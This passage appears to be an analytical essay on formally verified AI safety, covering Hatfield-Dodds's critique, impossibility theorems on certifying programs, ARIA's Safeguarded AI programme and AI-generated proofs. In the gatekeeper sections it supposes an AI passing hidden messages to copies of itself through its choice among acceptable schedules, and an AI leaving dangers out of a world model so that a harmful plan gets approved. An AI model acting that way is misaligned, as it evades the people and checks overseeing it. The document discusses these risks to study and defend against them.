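
Defenders reply that safety rarely requires exact prediction. A model can give a range for a quantity instead of an exact value, as long as the range contains the true value. For example, one can show that a machine stays below 50 degrees without knowing whether it will reach 37 or 42. Similarly, to screen a virus's DNA sequence, one could check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell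 membrane, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies that are designed to enter cells.

This reply shows that a full simulation of the body is unnecessary. The model is conservative, like SafeOpt's confidence band, but it also needs the premise that no dangerous virus enters cells by a route the model omits. Biologists can investigate that premise, which makes it better than a norm bound. But the test covers only one kind of harm, so a virus that attacks crops would pass.

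*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) criticizes a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify formally that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders say the proposal was only that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and a proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. That is far more feasible, but the board would still have to use ordinary biology to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless.

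### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, objects to the Guaranteed Safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, but not to formal verification in general. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because a developer who has proved an AI safe relative to a world model still has to convince everyone else that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

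Defenders answer that their approach at least states its assumptions, but this helps only where someone can judge them. A better answer is that once threat modelling has identified a threat, proof can rule out ways of carrying it out that nobody imagined. For example, someone had to notice that a travel agency's AI might send a passport to a stranger before a contract could forbid it. The proof requirement then covered every way of sending the passport through the contract's tools. The contract still won't cover threats that nobody thinks of.

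How much a proof adds therefore depends on where mistakes are likely. Servers can exchange messages in far more orders than anyone can review, and proofs seem to have prevented bugs caused by unexpected orderings in the verified distributed systems. For medical advice, a proof could show that following the advice is safe if it is correct, but that step is short. Nearly all the doubt is about whether the advice is correct, so testing by doctors is more useful.

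Critics also ask why anyone would plan to monitor a system that comes with a guarantee. Monitoring is needed because the guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, and monitoring can detect signs that one of them is false. The critics are right, though, that the word "guaranteed" suggests more than a conditional certificate can provide.

One of Hatfield-Dodds's objections is that even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Defenders mostly agree, and would have a gatekeeper check the AI's proposed actions without analysing the AI itself.

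An AI could still misuse its freedom to choose among acceptable actions. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the specification, the AI can convey 10 bits of information by choosing one, perhaps to a copy of itself, and repeated choices could spell out a message. Defenders suggest requiring a proof that the answer is unique, for example that it is the cheapest schedule, with ties broken alphabetically. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit if response time reveals nothing. This protection doesn't require understanding the AI's goals. But proving that no cheaper schedule exists can be much harder than proving that one schedule is acceptable, and for many tasks nobody can formally define the best answer.

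Defenders recommend their approach for power grids, supply chains and critical software, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. Critics object that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method can work, but use the dangers of general AI to argue that it matters. Defenders reply that many narrow applications would together reduce those dangers, because a hostile AI could do less damage if power stations and water systems ran on verified software. This would plausibly make society harder to attack, but it would not make the AI itself safe.

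Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would accept the restrictions. Some advocates want AI to serve only as a tool that writes verified software or answers formal questions. But a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. Machine learning will also outperform explicit software at many tasks, so competitors have a reason to keep using it. Defenders would therefore put gatekeepers into the infrastructure that a dangerous AI would need, such as DNA synthesizers. This could work for equipment with few manufacturers, but proving that a gatekeeper works does not ensure that everyone installs one.

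### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several recent papers prove limits on certifying AI, but their results are easy to overinterpret. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which ones may run. A program is safe if it never performs a specified forbidden action. The gatekeeper may approve a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

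In one example, a program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. The general proof replaces this search with an arbitrary computation, so the program is safe if and only if the computation never stops. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can confirm this for every computation that runs forever. Every safety checker therefore rejects some safe programs or approves some unsafe ones.

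One can even write a safe program that a given gatekeeper fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that would make the gatekeeper approve it. If it finds any, it performs the forbidden action. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program cannot approve this one, because finding such evidence would make the program unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. For the four gatekeepers that Pérez-Acle tested, this program was less than 1,000 characters longer than the gatekeeper.

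But rejecting this program does no harm, because it does no useful work. A gatekeeper has to approve the programs that people need and no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that this is possible whenever some checkable list contains all the needed programs and no forbidden ones. One way to get such a list is to approve only programs that come with a valid proof. The Airlock in the travel contract applies the same idea to single operations.

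A crude list can exclude many safe models. Pérez-Acle examined all small machine models with three to five states and approved only those in which the forbidden action appears nowhere. This rule approved no unsafe models. It approved 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

If programs have a time limit, all of them can be checked for safety, but a checker that is always right must sometimes run for about as long as the limit allows. Faster checks do well on ordinary programs. Among unsafe random programs with 24 instructions, 30.2 percent passed an 8-step test, 0.2 percent passed a 32-step test, and none passed a 128-step test. But a program written to defeat a particular faster checker did so at every time limit tested. Rounding errors in image classifiers are similar, in that they rarely cause failures by chance but are easy to exploit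 deliberately.

Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require a visible action by the program, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. A finite record can confirm that the program did this, but not that it will never do something forbidden. Such rules make certification easier, but a signature shows only that someone vouched for the action, so the rules may be less closely tied to what people want to prevent.

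Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a related result in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. No AI system that answers questions can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time, as they define those terms. A system is safe if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it is an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

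The proof uses a program that runs the system on the question of whether the program itself always stops. If the system outputs "yes", the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. A safe system cannot output "yes", because the answer would be false, so the program stops. People who trust the system can prove this because they assume the system is safe, but the system can never output that answer. If it used the same assumption to output "yes", the program would run forever, so the answer would be false and the system would not be safe.

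The theorem rules out an AI that never errs and at least matches people on every problem. It allows an AI that declines a few contrived questions. Panigrahy and Sharan also note that looser definitions can avoid the conflict and may suffice in practice.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. For certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next version will keep its current safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be, unless the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

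That conclusion does not follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and any modification leaves it able to answer at most one. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe therefore knows that the next one will not be. The hard part is finding out whether the current version is safe.

Under some rules for self-modification, whether a safe program will stay safe is undecidable, but developers can choose the rule. If a fixed checker outside the system installs a new version only when given a valid proof that it is safe, the system can keep changing and remain certified. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply when modifications are sufficiently restricted, though such restrictions also prevent some self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be certified,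 although the check may take impossibly long.

The same paper correctly proves that an unsafe program can pass any test that examines only finitely many of its outputs. The problem resembles the hidden dip in the drone's score. But the paper applies this result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, even though a verifier can also read the code. For example, reading a one-line program that always answers 0 is enough to know what it does on infinitely many inputs.

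*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the same mathematics that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that developers can build models from a finite set of operations they have already proved aligned. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a similar distinction about an earlier theorem on containing superintelligence. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* objects to popular summaries that presented the theorem as ruling out complex AI without unintended consequences.

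A theorem about robots is closer to the critics' worry, because it concerns premises. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) considers a robot that has an approximate model of its own motion and a few measurements of how it really moves. A certifier has to calculate a region that is sure to contain the robot's path. The paper proves that if the plan leads to a place with no measurements nearby, and the model's error there could be anything, the region must be infinitely wide.

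A limit on how quickly the error can change, like SafeOpt's slope limit, makes the region finite, but no amount of computing power can remove its remaining width. The gatekeeper theorems no longer apply when developers choose programs that are easy to verify. But here the robot needs either more measurements or a justified limit on the error, and that limit would be another assumption.

### How the largest public programme changed course

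Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme on provable AI safety, has moved toward applications that both sides consider promising. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, supports it with £59 million. An early version of the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gave the aim as developing the safety standards needed for transformational AI. In its original thesis of early 2024, ARIA planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in critical industries, and hoped that this would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through verifiable gatekeepers.

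In November 2025, ARIA stopped a planned £18 million effort to develop specialized machine learning for the gatekeeper. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework and the programme's director at the time, explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme shifted its work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

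ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It explains that the pace of progress had refuted its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme also changed because a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient.

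Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its current call for proposals, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each verified system. This combines proof with the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds called for.

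None of ARIA's stated reasons is that world models proved unworkable. The lack of consensus does support the critics' doubt that people would accept gatekeepers. The programme cancelled the round that would have tested world models more widely, so it has produced less evidence about them than it might have. Earlier projects continue. As an example of the work involved, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to model how medicines move from factories to patients. The revised thesis keeps physical systems as a later goal.

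### What cheap proofs change

The effort that proofs require is a much weaker argument against formal verification than it used to be. Ammann notes that this effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. But *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

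AI has also become better at verifying software. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 percent within a year. When AI had to write the program as well as the proof, it succeeded in 82 percent of cases with the verification language Dafny, but in only 27 percent with Lean. The seminar announcement *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) warns that methods for proving mathematical theorems do not transfer directly to software. Progress on mathematical problems therefore doesn't show how easily AI can verify a power station's control program.

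The objection about premises would remain even if proofs took no effort to produce. A flawless proof about a drone can still rest on a false norm bound. Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't depend on a premise about the physical world. It is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Mathematicians can read the formal statement and see that it means this, and no measurement of the world could make it false.

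Proofs that are easy to produce can help with premises indirectly. An engineer can have a proof redone for a hundred road conditions to find out how slippery the road may get before the certificate fails. A supplier can prove facts about its software that customers used to take on trust. But a certificate also needs inputs that no proof can supply, such as measurements of the real machine and judgements about what a definition should mean. Ammann expects that, as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding research on AI tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

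Some evidence suggests that AI can help check specifications. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces LeanTrail, a system in which an AI model compares a formal Lean project with the mathematical paper it is meant to express. On 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail correctly judged how completely the project covered each item in about 92 percent of cases. One model sometimes rated incomplete formalizations too highly, which is the dangerous error for safety, and another sometimes marked faithful ones as partial. The paper recommends that a person confirm any favourable verdict.

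LeanTrail also has an easier task than someone who checks a world model. It can compare one text with another, while someone checking a model of a power grid has to compare it with the grid itself. LeanTrail treats the paper as correct, so it cannot detect a requirement that the paper mistakenly omits.

Machine learning can help build models of physical systems from data. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to play against people, but it lacked the proven limit on its error that a safety certificate would need.

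If AI writes the world model as well as the proof, the safety guarantee also depends on the AI being reliable. An AI that wanted to get a harmful plan approved could leave the danger out of the model, and the proof would still be valid. Defenders therefore want people to audit the models and specifications. Ammann lists how much AI can help the programme as an open question, since this depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. Auditing may also become the bottleneck. Auditors can skip a proof that a trusted checker has accepted, but they have to read the definitions and assumptions, which AI agents can now produce much faster than people can review.
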